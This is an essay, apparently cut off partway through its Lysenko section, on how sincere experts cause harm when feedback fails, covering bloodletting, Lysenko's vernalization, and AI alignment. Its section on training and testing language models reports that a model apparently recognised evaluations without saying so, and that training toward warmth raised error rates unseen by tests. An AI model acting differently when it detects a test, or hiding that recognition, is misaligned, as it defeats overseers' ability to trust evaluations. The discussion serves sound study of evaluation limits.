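# When Good Intentions Are Not Enough: Expert Error Without Feedback, from Bloodletting to AI Alignment

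## The claim that careful people avoid harm, and how to test it

Most experts who act on other people's behalf, such as doctors, officials and engineers, want those people to end up better off. But medicine and agriculture have both gone through long periods in which respected practitioners repeated a harmful practice in good conscience because they could see no sign of the harm. These cases cast doubt on the natural assumption that well-meaning people with skill and patience will seldom do serious damage. That assumption matters again in artificial intelligence, where researchers work on *alignment*: making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, including when nobody can check. Many of these researchers are sincere and able. How much that should reassure anyone depends on how well sincerity and ability prevent harm when results are hard to see.

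*Sincere care* means a real wish to help, combined with skilled and conscientious work. The definition has to leave open whether the work helps. Otherwise, someone defending the claim that careful people avoid harm could answer every disaster by saying that those responsible had not truly been careful, and no evidence could count against the claim.

### A weak claim and a strong one

In its weak form, the claim is that care raises the chance of a good result. It would count against the claim if careful people did no better than careless people at the same work. Personnel psychologists have studied something close to this for a century as *conscientiousness*, a family of personality traits that includes being disciplined, organised and responsible. *Big five personality traits and performance* (2021), which pools 54 earlier meta-analyses covering about 555,000 people, puts the correlation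 between conscientiousness and performance at 0.19, where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one. That is the highest figure for any of the five broad traits psychologists usually measure, but it is still small, accounting for less than 4 per cent of the variation in performance between people. *The Validity of Conscientiousness Is Overestimated in the Prediction of Job Performance* (Kepes and McDaniel, 2015) reanalysed the largest collection of data on the subject and found that some earlier estimates had overstated the link by around 30 per cent, mainly because studies with small effects were missing from the journals.

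The weak claim holds, but the benefit varies with the work. According to the University of Minnesota's *Conscientiousness is top personality predictor of positive career and work-related outcomes*, a summary of a review by Mike Wilmot and Deniz Ones, conscientiousness helps job performance most when people pursue conventional goals in predictable environments. Wilmot says in the University of Toronto's *Being conscientious is one of the strongest predictors of success* that the effect appears weaker in highly complex jobs. Studies of this sort also don't test whether the job itself does any good, so a physician who bled his patients punctually and kept good notes might have scored very well.

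The strong form of the claim is that care reliably avoids harm. One bad outcome does not refute it, since a good surgeon loses some patients to chance. Refuting it takes a pattern in which skilled and sincere people harm those they mean to help for years, and their care does nothing to stop it. Several such patterns in unrelated fields would show that care does not reliably avoid harm, at least in work of that kind. A defender can reasonably reply that careful people check their results and correct their mistakes. They often do, but this depends on whether they can see the results.

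### Clifford's shipowner

In 1877 the English mathematician W. K. Clifford, in *The Ethics of Belief*, described a shipowner who was about to send an old ship to sea full of emigrants. He doubted that it was seaworthy, but an overhaul would have been expensive. He reminded himself that the ship had survived many voyages and storms, put his trust in Providence, and dismissed his suspicions of the builders. By the time it sailed he sincerely believed it was safe, and he wished the passengers well. The ship sank, and he collected the insurance. Clifford holds him guilty of the deaths because he "had no right to believe on such evidence as was before him". Clifford then supposes that the ship had arrived safely, on this voyage and many later ones, and says the owner would be "not one jot" less guilty.

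The story separates three questions that people tend to confuse: whether the owner meant well, whether his belief was justified, and whether his method was reliable. He meant well when the ship left. His belief was unjustified because he had reached it by stifling his doubts when he could have ordered an inspection, and the version in which the ship arrives safely makes clear that being right would not have justified it either. Clifford gives less attention to the third question, which is how often an owner who decided this way would send out a sound ship. Nobody can answer that by searching his conscience. The owner relied mainly on the ship's record, but every ship that sinks has returned from all her earlier voyages, so an owner whose ship is about to sink sees the same unbroken record as one whose ship is sound.

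The shipowner is too easy a test of the strong claim, though, because he was not careful. The Spectator complained in January 1877 that Clifford was hardly justified in using such a man to illustrate the wickedness of credulity. The British health researcher Iain Chalmers offers a harder case in *Trying to Do More Good than Harm in Policy and Practice* (2003). He argues that professionals usually act "with the best of intentions" and occasionally do more harm than good, and he uses himself as the example. As a newly qualified doctor in the 1960s, he bought Benjamin Spock's bestselling manual on child care and marked a passage recommending that babies sleep on their stomachs, partly because a baby on its back might choke on vomit. He passed the advice on, as did countless others. He writes that it led to thousands and perhaps tens of thousands of avoidable infant deaths.

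Chalmers had not suppressed any doubts. He had a respected source and a plausible mechanism, and by the ordinary standards of his profession he was entitled to believe what he read. Spock's learning and good character were evidence that the advice was honest, but not that anyone had found out which sleeping position had fewer infant deaths.

A doctor or a parent also cannot always wait for better evidence. The American philosopher William James made a similar argument in reply to Clifford in 1896. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Belief* (2010), James thought belief without sufficient evidence was permissible, and sometimes obligatory, when the evidence cannot settle a momentous question and doing nothing is itself a choice. A parent, for example, has to put a baby down in some position. Clifford had already conceded a good part of this. He thought people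 often have a duty to act on probabilities, because acting and observing the "fruits" gives them evidence for later beliefs, but that reason depends on someone having a chance to observe the results.

### Six ways in which feedback fails

*Feedback* is information about an action's results that reaches the person who acted and could change what they do next. Lancaster University's *Feedback* traces one engineering form of it to Harold Black, who used it to stabilise amplifiers in 1927. The circuit returns its output to the input, compares it with the desired outcome and corrects the difference. People need much the same things to correct their work. A cook must taste the soup, know how it ought to taste and have salt within reach, and without any one of these even the most devoted cook cannot improve it. Six conditions can break this loop.

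1. *No comparison.* A man takes a herbal remedy for a cold and is well within the week, as he probably would have been anyway. He lacks a *comparison group*: similar cases handled differently, which show what would have happened without the action.
2. *Late or hidden results.* A hotel guest who slept badly says nothing at the desk and never returns. The manager goes on buying the same mattresses.
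3. *A proxy in place of the goal.* A *proxy* is something people measure in place of the result that matters. A teacher drills a class on past examination papers, and the marks rise while the pupils understand no more than before.
4. *Punished bad news.* A head chef shouts at any waiter who brings back a plate, so the waiters learn to apologise to the customer and keep quiet in the kitchen.
5. *An adversarial target.* This is a person or system whose behaviour adapts to the checks placed on it. Drivers brake for the speed camera and accelerate once past it. The adaptation requires no intent: a gardener who pulls up every seedling that looks like a weed will, in time, have weeds that look like the crop.
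6. *Errors that cannot be undone.* Someone fells an old tree to let in more light and regrets it the same afternoon. The feedback is quick and clear, and can help only with the next tree.

These conditions come in degrees and often occur together. With the advice on infant sleep, the comparison was missing and the results were scattered. A single doctor saw few of the deaths, and could not tell from any one of them whether the baby would have lived if it had slept on its back. People can also correct these conditions. Chalmers reports that death rates fell to between a half and a quarter of their earlier levels after researchers recognised the danger and campaigns reversed the advice. That drop is too large to put down to chance.

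### Why famous failures prove less than they seem to

Disasters chosen to match each item on a list like this, such as bloodletting and Trofim Lysenko's Soviet agronomy, are weak evidence about careful people in general. Anyone can find such examples, because people remember failures and write books about them but rarely write about bridges that stay up. Ten notorious cases are consistent with careful experts going badly wrong in one field out of three or in one out of a thousand, because nobody has counted the fields in which things went well.

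The historical record is also biased in the other direction, because it omits practices whose harm no one has yet detected. Chalmers adds that researchers are less likely to present disappointing results at meetings, publish them promptly and in full, or cite them afterwards. For example, missing small effects inflated the figures for conscientiousness, which made care look more effective than it was.

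Part of the remedy is to gather all the relevant studies, successful or not. The other part is to make a fair comparison, and the standard method is the randomised trial, in which chance decides who receives the treatment or programme. The groups then differ only by chance, even in ways no researcher thought to measure. Chalmers describes two well-intentioned social programmes, and it took comparison groups to show that one did harm and the other helped. "Scared straight" schemes, meant to frighten teenage delinquents out of crime, increased offending. The staff of an education and training programme for high school dropouts agreed to a randomised trial although they feared it would find no benefit. The trial showed that the programme worked, and it expanded to fifteen sites.

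Different kinds of evidence therefore bear on different parts of the claim.

| Kind of evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Case history | That skilled, sincere people can do harm for a long time, and by what route | How often this happens |
| Controlled trial | Whether one practice did better than an alternative | Whether other practices work |
| Survey of trials | How often the practices under test helped, made no difference or did harm | The rate among practices that nobody tested |
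| Study of judgement | In which settings experience makes experts more accurate | Whether a new field resembles those settings |
| Formal argument | What must follow from stated assumptions | Whether the assumptions hold |
| Experiment on AI models | What a given way of training produces, beside a comparison | Whether systems in ordinary use behave the same way |
| Observation in use | What happens outside the laboratory | What would have happened otherwise, and what nobody noticed or reported |

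### How developers train and test a language model

A *language model* is a program that takes in text and produces text. Its developers train it rather than write its behaviour line by line. The model is a network of simple processing units, joined by connections whose strengths are called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes *pre-training* as the usual first stage. The model works through an enormous body of text, typically predicting the next word, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result, called a base model, has learned a great deal about language and the world but is not yet a dependable assistant.

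In *post-training*, which comes next, developers may give the model examples of good answers to imitate. They also use *reinforcement learning*, in which the model produces answers, each answer is rewarded or penalised, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make whatever was rewarded more likely. The reward can come from human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check that the answer is correct. All these training signals are, to some degree, proxies for what developers want. Predicting the next word is only partly the same as giving accurate and helpful information, and people may prefer the more flattering of two answers.

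An *evaluation* is a test of a model's behaviour or abilities, usually run before release. It may consist of exam questions, harmful requests the model should refuse, or a staged situation where the model could do damage. Developers typically alternate between post-training and testing until the results meet their specifications. This ordinary quality control also selects for models that pass the tests, which can turn a system into an adversarial target without anyone intending it.

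A model that passes its tests may still be unsafe. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap" between performance in tests and behaviour in real use. In one study it cites, researchers trained models to sound warm and empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or offering unsafe medical advice, yet their scores on standard tests stayed close to those of more reliable models. If someone finds a fault after release, a company can change a model that runs on its own computers but cannot recall one whose weights the public has downloaded.

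Developers can run comparisons far more easily than Chalmers could as a young doctor, because they can copy a model, change one word of a request and run it again a thousand times. They learn how the model behaves this way, but the causes lie in its weights, which no person wrote. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, likes his co-founder Chris Olah's remark that these systems are "grown more than they are built", and says that developers cannot explain at any precise level why a model chooses one word over another. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025), Martin Wattenberg of Harvard makes a similar comparison with a gardener, who can water a tomato plant and weed around it without knowing how it works.

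Researchers have ways to examine what happens inside a model between reading a request and answering it. During that time the model represents the text as long lists of numbers, and Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents a method for turning those numbers into readable sentences. One copy of the model describes the numbers, a second copy tries to rebuild them from the description alone, and training rewards the pair when the rebuilt numbers are close to the originals. Accurate rebuilding is itself a proxy, used because nobody can directly check whether a description is true. The descriptions sometimes contain invented details, so Anthropic looks for recurring themes and tries to confirm them by other means.

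Some of the descriptions contained signs that Anthropic's model Claude had recognised it was being tested. These signs appeared in 26 per cent of cases on a widely used set of programming problems and 16 per cent in a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while writing code, compared with less than 1 per cent in a sample of ordinary conversations. In the destructive-actions test, Claude never mentioned any such suspicion in its written output. Recognising a test need not change what a model does in it, but a developer who reads only the output cannot tell which good results came from a model that had recognised the test.

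## Bloodletting: a practice that experience seemed to confirm

European doctors drew blood from the sick for more than two thousand years. They opened a vein with a small blade called a lancet or put leeches on the skin. In the early nineteenth century, many of the most respected doctors thought bleeding was the best treatment they had for fever and pneumonia. These doctors watched their patients closely, but most of what they saw would have encouraged them whether or not the bleeding helped.

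### Why able doctors bled

The oldest justification was the theory of humours, which later doctors took from the ancient physician Galen. It held that health was a balance among four fluids (blood, phlegm, yellow bile and black bile), and that a doctor could treat a fever by drawing off the excess. By 1800 other theories led to the same treatment. The Paris doctor François Broussais taught that all fevers came from inflamed organs, and his followers put leeches on the skin over the organ they suspected. The epidemiologist Alfredo Morabia reports in the James Lind Library's *The bloodletting controversy* that France imported 42 million leeches in 1833. Drakman (2024), in *The Open Body Closed*, draws on 8,807 annual reports by Swedish provincial doctors and finds hardly any mention of humours or balance. These doctors thought of the body as a system of flowing liquids, and they bled patients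 to clear blockages and get the blood moving.

Doctors kept bleeding patients even as their reasons for it changed, probably because they could see that it did something. Warner (1980), in *Therapeutic Explanation and the Edinburgh Bloodletting Controversy*, describes an epidemic of fever that reached Edinburgh in 1817. Doctors tried wine, sweating and cold water without success, then turned to bleeding. It slowed the pulse, lowered the temperature, eased delirium and let the patient sleep. In the city's next such epidemic, in the late 1820s, they generally bled patients until they fainted, after losing 20 to 24 ounces, or well over half a litre. One physician remembered twenty or thirty bleedings on a typical morning of his student days, and a floor so wet with blood that it was hard to cross. The nineteenth-century essay *Stimulation vs. Depletion* lists the eminent British physicians Gregory,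 Alison and Watson among those who had themselves been bled heavily for acute illnesses and felt much better for it.

Calm was a poor sign of recovery, because a feverish patient who has lost a lot of blood will lie quiet whether or not the disease is receding. But many patients did recover. *The possible effects of iron loss from bloodletting on mortality from pneumonia* (Brabin, 2021) compiles hospital figures from the period, in which about four in five pneumonia patients who were bled survived. A doctor who bled all his pneumonia patients would therefore have seen about four recoveries for every death, with no unbled patients to compare them with.

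The deaths did little to shake his confidence, because he could blame them on bleeding too late or too little. A doctor named Mosely, who had practised for years in Jamaica, warned that a timid bleeding in yellow fever wasted time "which can never be regained", and remarked in passing that doctors never took enough. Anyone who accepted this could take each death as a reason to bleed the next patient sooner and more heavily. Doctors could also damage their reputations by not bleeding. Perkins, in *Blood-Letting in Pneumonia* (1896), recalled that forty years earlier a doctor who lost an unbled pneumonia patient would have roused the neighbourhood against him.

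Some historians have treated bleeding as mainly a ritual that reassured patients and made the doctor look competent. Drakman objects that doctors could calm people just as visibly with opium or alcohol. The Swedish doctors she studied gave medical reasons for bleeding and looked for medical results.

### Benjamin Rush in Philadelphia

Benjamin Rush, a professor of medicine and a signer of the Declaration of Independence, bled his patients, but his conduct suggests that he was not indifferent to them. Yellow fever struck Philadelphia in August 1793 and killed perhaps five thousand people. More than a third of the inhabitants fled. Rush stayed, and for five or six weeks at least fifty people sought his help almost every day. He turned down extravagant fees. Three of his pupils and his sister died. When he fell ill in September, he took the treatment he gave his patients, and when he had a worse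 attack in October, one of his pupils bled him again.

Rush tried other treatments first. *An account of the bilious remitting yellow fever* (1794) describes his use of bark (the source of quinine), wine, brandy, blisters and blankets dipped in warm vinegar. Three of thirteen patients recovered, and he believed even those three would have recovered sooner if left to nature. He then consulted Edward Stevens, a doctor from the West Indies, who recommended more bark and buckets of cold water. Rush gave four patients the cold baths, and three died. Next, he searched his library and found an old manuscript on an epidemic in Virginia, which described how patients with little pulse had revived after being purged. Rush made a violent purge from a mercury compound and a plant root, and four of the first five people who took it recovered.

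He turned to bleeding next. He was cautious at first, because in early September two of his patients seemed to have died from being bled without his knowledge. He started by taking small amounts of blood, liked the effects and took more. On 10 September he thanked God in his notebook that of a hundred patients he had visited or prescribed for that day, "I have lost none". By 12 September he was recommending bleeding for patients with slow pulses as well as fast ones.

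Rush kept records, and his failures earlier in the epidemic had changed his mind more than once. But his figure covers a single day, when many of the hundred must still have been ill, and it leaves out anyone who had died earlier in the week. His later patients were also probably less severely ill than his first ones. Doctors now know that most people who fall ill with yellow fever have a mild illness lasting less than a week, while about 15 per cent go on to a second, far more dangerous phase. The first August cases to reach a well-known professor were likely to be severe. By September his success had brought him a flood of new patients, and his printed directions told people to begin the purges at the first headache or chill.

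Some of Rush's patients may not have had yellow fever. William Currie, another Philadelphia doctor, announced on 20 September that the city had no more than 40 or 50 true cases and over a thousand cases of an ordinary autumn fever, and that Rush was curing the autumn fever. Rush replied that two epidemics of unequal force could not exist together for long. Within two weeks Currie conceded, and declared that every doctor practising in the city agreed on bleeding and purging where there were signs of inflammation.

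Other doctors also had successes. Adam Kuhn, who used bark, wine and cold water, reported that three of four patients he had seen early in the disease were well, which is about as good as Rush's four in five. Alexander Hamilton, the Secretary of the Treasury, recovered under Stevens's care and recommended Stevens's method in a letter to the city's College of Physicians, which the newspapers printed. Rush recovered after bleeding and mercury and recommended those. Both men reported their experience sincerely, but neither could know how he would have fared under the other's treatment.

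Historians can estimate how many people died in 1793, but they have no trustworthy death rates for comparing Rush's patients with Kuhn's or Stevens's. The doctors never agreed on who had the disease, and they did not treat similar groups of people. Critics at the time pointed to the deaths in Rush's own household, which he blamed on exhaustion and on contagion his patients had brought into the house. His confidence also affected people he never treated. He had urged his friends to leave the city, but on 12 September he told the public that leaving was no longer necessary because, with early treatment, the fever was no more dangerous than measles or influenza.

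### The soldiers of Lesassier Hamilton

Around 1643 the Flemish physician Jan Baptist van Helmont proposed a fair test of bloodletting. He challenged his rivals to divide fever patients into two groups by casting lots and to bleed only one group. *The ‘bloody Moloch’*, a history of the practice, notes that some regard this as the first proposal for a randomised trial. There is no record of anyone accepting the challenge.

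The earliest reported comparison of bleeding with no bleeding that resembles a modern trial comes from Alexander Lesassier Hamilton, a British army surgeon who served in the Peninsular War. At the end of his 1816 thesis for an Edinburgh medical degree, he reported that he and two other surgeons had taken 366 sick soldiers in rotation, so that each treated a third of them. The soldiers received the same care and comforts as nearly as possible. Hamilton and a surgeon named Anderson never bled their patients; Hamilton lost four and Anderson lost two. The third surgeon bled his patients, and 35 of them died. About 29 per cent of the patients treated with bleeding died, compared with under 3 per cent of those treated without it.

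If the report is true, it is very strong evidence against bloodletting. Assigning the men in rotation was a reasonable guard against one surgeon getting the sicker ones. One surgeon did all the bleeding, so his other habits could have contributed to the deaths, but it is hard to think of one that would multiply deaths more than tenfold.

Hamilton's biographer, Lisa Rosner, thinks the trial was "almost certainly a fabrication". Hamilton's very detailed diaries never mention it, and he was also a novelist, an unfaithful husband and an unreliable debtor. Iain Milne and Iain Chalmers, writing for the James Lind Library in 2014, defend him. They point out that he noted the name, age, disease, diet and treatment of each of his patients, and that he made his hospitals send in their returns by seven every morning. The army commended him publicly for this work. They argue that such a man might well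 have run the trial, and they see no strong reason to doubt him.

The same evidence could support Rosner, since a man who wrote down that much might be expected to mention an experiment in which 41 soldiers died. Milne and Chalmers argue more convincingly that even if Hamilton invented the trial, he evidently understood in 1816 what a fair comparison required, because he thought that rotation and equal care would impress his examiners. The figures seem to have changed nobody's practice. During Hamilton's divorce, a solicitor deposited Hamilton's papers in a trunk at the Royal College of Physicians of Edinburgh, and nobody catalogued them in detail until 1987.

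### Pierre Louis counts his patients

Pierre Louis, a Paris clinician who doubted Broussais's theory, published a more trustworthy set of figures in 1828 and enlarged it into a book in 1835. He selected 77 pneumonia patients from his case records at the hospital of La Charité, all of whom had been in perfect health before they fell ill. He was strict about the diagnosis. When Morabia and a colleague showed one of his case descriptions to 43 modern chest physicians, all accepted his definition of pneumonia.

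Louis then divided the patients by the day on which they first lost blood.

| | First bled on days 1 to 4 | First bled on days 5 to 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 41 | 36 |
| Died | 44% | 25% |
| Average age | 41 | 38 |
| Average length of illness | about 3 days shorter | |

The deaths astonished Louis, who called the result "startling and apparently absurd". He explained it partly by the patients' ages. The average ages were close, but patients over fifty were nearly twice as numerous among those bled at the outset, and he thought this must have affected the number of deaths. He also saw that patients bled later might already have survived the worst of the disease. A man who died on the third day could not have had his first bleeding on the sixth. Louis compared the severity of symptoms in the two groups and found no difference, but that comparison could not account for patients who had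 died before a late bleeding was possible.

The groups were also small. Morabia reanalysed the data and found that the early group did worse, with a *p-value* of 0.07. This means that if the timing of bleeding made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about seven times in a hundred. Researchers conventionally require fewer than five. So the data do not show that early bleeding killed people, though Morabia thinks they make any protective effect highly unlikely.

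That last step isn't justified, because all 77 pneumonia patients were bled, so Louis couldn't see how the disease progressed without bleeding. He compared early bleeding with late bleeding. If both had been equally harmful or equally helpful, the two groups would have died at the same rate and he would have missed the effect.

The shorter illness is also hard to interpret. Morabia's *P. C. A. Louis and the birth of clinical epidemiology* (1996) finds that early bleeding seemed to shorten the disease in patients who survived it, while perhaps raising the number who died. Bleeding might have sped recovery, or it might have killed the weakest patients and left survivors who would have recovered faster anyway. In the second case, a doctor looking only at the survivors would still have seen an apparent benefit.

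Louis understood the principle, but his data did not allow him to apply it fully. In his *Recherches sur les effets de la saignée dans quelques maladies inflammatoires* (1835), he imagined an epidemic in which doctors took five hundred patients "indiscriminately" for one treatment and five hundred for another, then compared the deaths. He argued that in groups of that size, the differences between individuals would even out. He called this approach the numerical method.

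Louis concluded that bleeding had a limited effect but that doctors should still use it in severe inflammation of an important organ. He preferred the lancet to leeches, though he gave no figures to support this. Drakman notes that Louis later complained that people had misread him as rejecting bleeding in inflammation, when he had shown that it was necessary.

### The Edinburgh dispute

Most doctors in Edinburgh had nearly stopped bleeding patients by the time anyone there argued publicly about the practice. Warner traces the change to 1831, when typhus replaced the relapsing fever of the earlier epidemics. Doctors at first bled typhus patients as heavily as before, but these patients fainted after losing two or three ounces of blood, so doctors gave them alcohol and other support instead. This feedback worked well because patients fainted within minutes of being bled, and doctors could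 notice that without a comparison group. Over the next twenty years doctors also gave up bleeding for most cases of pneumonia, though they continued to teach that it was right in principle.

William Alison, the senior figure in Edinburgh medicine, proposed that inflammatory diseases had changed since the early 1830s from a strong type, which needed bleeding, to a weak type, in which patients could not tolerate it. If so, doctors had been right to bleed patients in 1820 and were also right to refrain in 1850. Others thought that people had changed, and blamed town life, tea and coffee, railways or tobacco.

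Alison had reasons for his view. The prevailing epidemic fever really had changed, and he openly acknowledged that modern pathology had contributed to the decline of bleeding. Carter, in *Edinburgh Bloodletting Controversy*, calls him the most subtle and profound participant in the debate. But one of his arguments shows how a strong theory can accommodate contrary evidence. Homeopaths were treating pneumonia without bleeding, which finally provided some unbled patients to observe, and those patients did unexpectedly well. Alison took their recovery as evidence that the disease must have become milder.

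His opponent was John Hughes Bennett, a younger professor who had trained in France and Germany and had never practised during the years of heavy bleeding. In 1855 Bennett told his students that inflammation had not changed at all and that the old bleedings had always been useless or harmful. His argument began with laboratory work. He believed that in pneumonia, fluid leaks from the blood into the lung, and the body clears it by growing new cells out of it. This growth needs nourishment, so he thought doctors should feed patients beef tea rather than bleed them. Biologists have since abandoned this account of where cells come from. Bennett's treatment was better than that of earlier doctors, but it too rested on a mistaken theory.

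Bennett also had statistics. His *On the Treatment of Pneumonia by Restoratives* (1865) reported 129 cases from his wards at the Royal Infirmary. All 105 patients without complications recovered, and only four of the other 24 died. He invited doubters to inspect the ward books. But most of the profession had sided with Alison in the 1850s. Warner attributes this partly to anxiety about status, since agreeing with Bennett meant admitting that Edinburgh's revered medical teachers had been harming patients for years.

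But Alison's theory also exposed a gap in Bennett's case. Bennett compared his patients with those of earlier decades, and if pneumonia had become milder, deaths would have fallen whatever the doctors did. Only a comparison of bled and unbled patients in the same years could have settled whether bleeding helped.

### What the nineteenth-century death rates show

Nobody made that comparison on any scale. The best substitute is Brabin's collection of European and American hospital reports, most from 1820 to 1859. Doctors bled 2,648 of the pneumonia patients, and 19.9 per cent of them died. Of the 3,486 treated in other ways, 12.8 per cent died. The bled patients were therefore about one and a half times as likely to die, and a difference that large among so many patients is very unlikely to be due to chance.

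The difference between bled and unbled patients may still have causes other than bleeding. Doctors recorded most of the unbled patients after the practice had declined, and the reports differ in their definitions of pneumonia, the patients' ages and the other drugs they took. Four of Brabin's investigators reported on both groups, usually in different years, which at least keeps the hospital the same.

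| Hospital and investigator | Died with bleeding | Died without bleeding |
|---|---|---|
| Stockholm, Huss | 120 of 1,040 (11.5%) | 161 of 1,576 (10.2%) |
| Vienna, Dietl | 17 of 85 (20%) | 36 of 295 (12.2%) |
| London, Todd | 4 of 25 (16%) | 6 of 53 (11.3%) |
| Edinburgh, Bennett | 222 of 648 (34.3%) | 3 of 115 (2.6%) |

All four comparisons favour treatment without bleeding, but the differences vary widely in size. In Stockholm, which has by far the most patients, stopping bleeding made almost no difference. In Edinburgh deaths fell by more than nine-tenths, more than one would expect from stopping a single treatment. Much of the overall gap comes from Edinburgh. Without the three sets of figures that Bennett supplied, the death rates in Brabin's collection are about 15 per cent with bleeding and 13 per cent without, and chance could explain a difference that small.

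Brabin thinks such mixed groups could only lead to unreliable conclusions, although he judges that the data arguably show harm overall. He also suggests that moderate bleeding early in an infection might sometimes have helped, because it removes iron that bacteria need and so could slow their growth. In Louis's records and a set from Boston, survivors bled within two days of falling ill recovered in about 12 days on average, compared with 18 for the rest. But bleeding two litres would remove a quarter of a man's iron and leave him anaemic and short of oxygen. The evidence against heavy bleeding is therefore fairly good, but nobody has properly tested a small, early bleeding.

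### What ended it

Edinburgh's doctors were giving up bloodletting more than twenty years before Bennett challenged them. This does not fit well with the philosopher Joseph Agassi's view, which Carter quotes in *The Decline of Therapeutic Bloodletting and the Collapse of Traditional Medicine*, that doctors abandoned bleeding only after someone had tested and refuted the claim that it helped. Louis published earlier than Bennett, but he recommended bleeding.

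Sweden fits even less well. Drakman searched the indexes of the two main Swedish medical journals, and the papers of the main medical society, for the whole century and found no debate about whether bleeding worked. Doctors went from reporting that they had bled people to complaining that quacks and peasants did so. In 1860 a Dr Malmberg was pleased to report that he had begun sternly rebuking those who practised this "despicable art", although he had prescribed bleeding himself two years before.

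Drakman's explanation is that doctors had come to picture the body as a closed container with a limited store of energy, so lost blood now looked like waste. Her best evidence is how they interpreted a weak pulse. In 1845 a Swedish doctor who found a farmer with an axe wound to the head and almost no pulse immediately opened a vein to get the blood moving. By the 1870s a surgical author was interpreting a weak pulse as a sign that a patient had lost too much blood. Once doctors made that change, what they saw at the bedside began to count as evidence against bleeding, even though they had no new facts about who lived and who died. But Drakman admits that her reports cannot show why the picture changed. She rejects the explanation that patients began refusing to be bled because it only raises the question of why they did, and her own explanation raises the same kind of question about doctors.

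Numbers did have some influence. Brabin credits Louis with prompting hospitals in seven countries to publish their pneumonia deaths within twenty years. According to *Of Bloodletting in Pneumonia* (1853), the main hospital in Vienna had bled no pneumonia patient since 1844, and 681 of 750 recovered on little more than gum-water and mild medicines. Figures like these showed that a doctor could leave out bleeding without disaster, which he could not have learned from any amount of experience bleeding patients. They could not prove that bleeding killed people. They were probably most useful in keeping doctors from returning to the practice. Bennett wrote that he published his 129 cases in 1865 because others were trying to bring bleeding back.

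However, some doctors had to stop bleeding patients before anyone could count the results, and they seem to have first stopped because patients fainted and ideas about disease changed. The figures did not end the practice either. William Osler, perhaps the most admired physician of his generation, recommended taking about half a litre of blood in pneumonia in the first edition of his textbook in 1892. The advice remained in later editions until 1947, by then as a way to relieve a failing heart. Nobody has run a randomised trial of bleeding for pneumonia.

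## Lysenko's agronomy: when bad results could not be reported

Doctors never properly compared bleeding with not bleeding, but Soviet agronomists did test the best-known method of Trofim Lysenko (1898–1976), an agronomist from a Ukrainian peasant family. Within a few years of its introduction, they compared treated and untreated wheat and found that the treatment made almost no difference to the harvest. Lysenko nevertheless rose to the top of Soviet agricultural science, and in 1948 the government adopted his theories and stopped the teaching of genetics. The tests had little effect on policy, largely because reporting such results had become dangerous.

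### What vernalization does

Farmers sow winter wheat in autumn. The young plants need a long spell of cold before they can flower, so winter wheat sown in spring produces leaves but little or no grain that year. Spring varieties need much less cold. Winter wheat can yield well, but a hard winter with little snow may kill it. Flores (2021), in *Making Sense of the Lysenko Affair*, reports that Ukraine lost five million hectares of wheat in one year of the late 1920s and seven million in the next.

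*Vernalization* supplies the cold before sowing. Workers soak the seed until it starts to sprout and then keep it cool. Zhivotovsky (2014), in *Неизвестный Лысенко* ("The Unknown Lysenko"), a book defending Lysenko, gives the chilling time as four to seven weeks for winter wheat and one to two weeks at 5 to 10°C for spring wheat, which ripens sooner after the treatment. Winter wheat chilled this way can be sown in spring and still bear grain that summer.

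This part of Lysenko's work was sound, and plant breeders still chill seed to cross varieties that would otherwise flower at different times. But the effect was already known. *Lysenkoism Against Genetics* (Borinskaya, Ermolaev and Kolchinsky, 2019) lists earlier studies in the United States, Russia and Germany, none of which had found that chilling seed increased yields.

Lysenko also claimed that vernalization would raise yields greatly and that plants would pass the change on to their offspring, so a farmer could turn a winter variety into a spring one. Geneticists already knew that the second claim was false. Chilling prepares a plant to flower, but its seeds need chilling again. The first claim was at least possible, since a crop that ripens a few days early may escape a summer drought. Anyone with a field could test it by sowing treated and untreated seed side by side and weighing the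 grain.

### Evidence from small plots and farm returns

Lysenko did his early work on plants and temperature at a breeding station in Azerbaijan under a prominent specialist in agricultural statistics, so he had good advice available on how to run an experiment. In November 1929 four leading plant scientists, including the breeder Petr Lisitsyn, wrote in the agricultural press that vernalization was promising but needed thorough testing before farms adopted it widely. The authorities ignored them and ordered farms to begin using it in 1931.

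Lysenko then collected much of his evidence by sending questionnaires to the farms. From the replies, he claimed that vernalization raised wheat yields by 15 per cent. But unless a farm had also sown untreated seed on similar land for comparison, differences in soil or weather could easily have raised or lowered its yield by that much.

Managers of collective farms also had good reason to report success. They worked under a state plan, and vernalization was an order from above. A manager who reported a poor result risked being suspected of carrying out the order badly, and he often couldn't disprove it because the procedure was so delicate. Zhivotovsky explains that a small error in temperature or moisture could overheat the seed, or produce sprouts so long that they broke in the sowing machine. Each variety also needed its own schedule. Officials could therefore blame the farm for any failure,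 much as doctors had blamed deaths on bleeding the patient too late.

Lysenko's evidence that he could change heredity was weaker still. In 1937 he announced that he had converted a winter wheat called Kooperatorka into a spring wheat. Flores reports that the experiment used two plants and that one died. The survivor might have come from a stray seed or an accidental cross. Critics told Lysenko that only controlled experiments with genetically pure plants could give reproducible results, but he had no patience with this and moved on to another subject.

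### The field tests

In 1935, the wheat breeder Pyotr Konstantinov analysed yields from proper field comparisons. He, Lisitsyn and the Bulgarian geneticist Doncho Kostov then published several years of results from many testing stations. On average, vernalized wheat yielded hardly more than untreated wheat. The stations had different soils and weather, so local bad luck could not easily explain the result. Lisitsyn was also hard to dismiss as an enemy of the method, since he had called it promising in 1929.

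An average gain near zero meant a loss for the farmer, because vernalization required extra labour and seed. According to the online magazine Huxley, farms had to sow at double the usual rate. Borinskaya and colleagues say that the treatment also reduced germination and that by 1935 it had proved unrealistically laborious or even harmful.

The official area of vernalized crops nevertheless kept growing.

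| Year | Area of vernalized crops, as given by Huxley |
|---|---|
| 1935 | 2.1 million hectares |
| 1937 | 8.9 million hectares |
| 1940 | 14 million hectares |

The last figure is about an eighth of all the cultivated land in the country. It may be too high, since farms under orders to vernalize had a reason to claim they had. Flores writes that in the 1940s local officials increasingly dropped the method while the praise for Lysenko continued. If so, those officials had learned from the results, but they dropped the method quietly and their superiors kept hearing that it worked.

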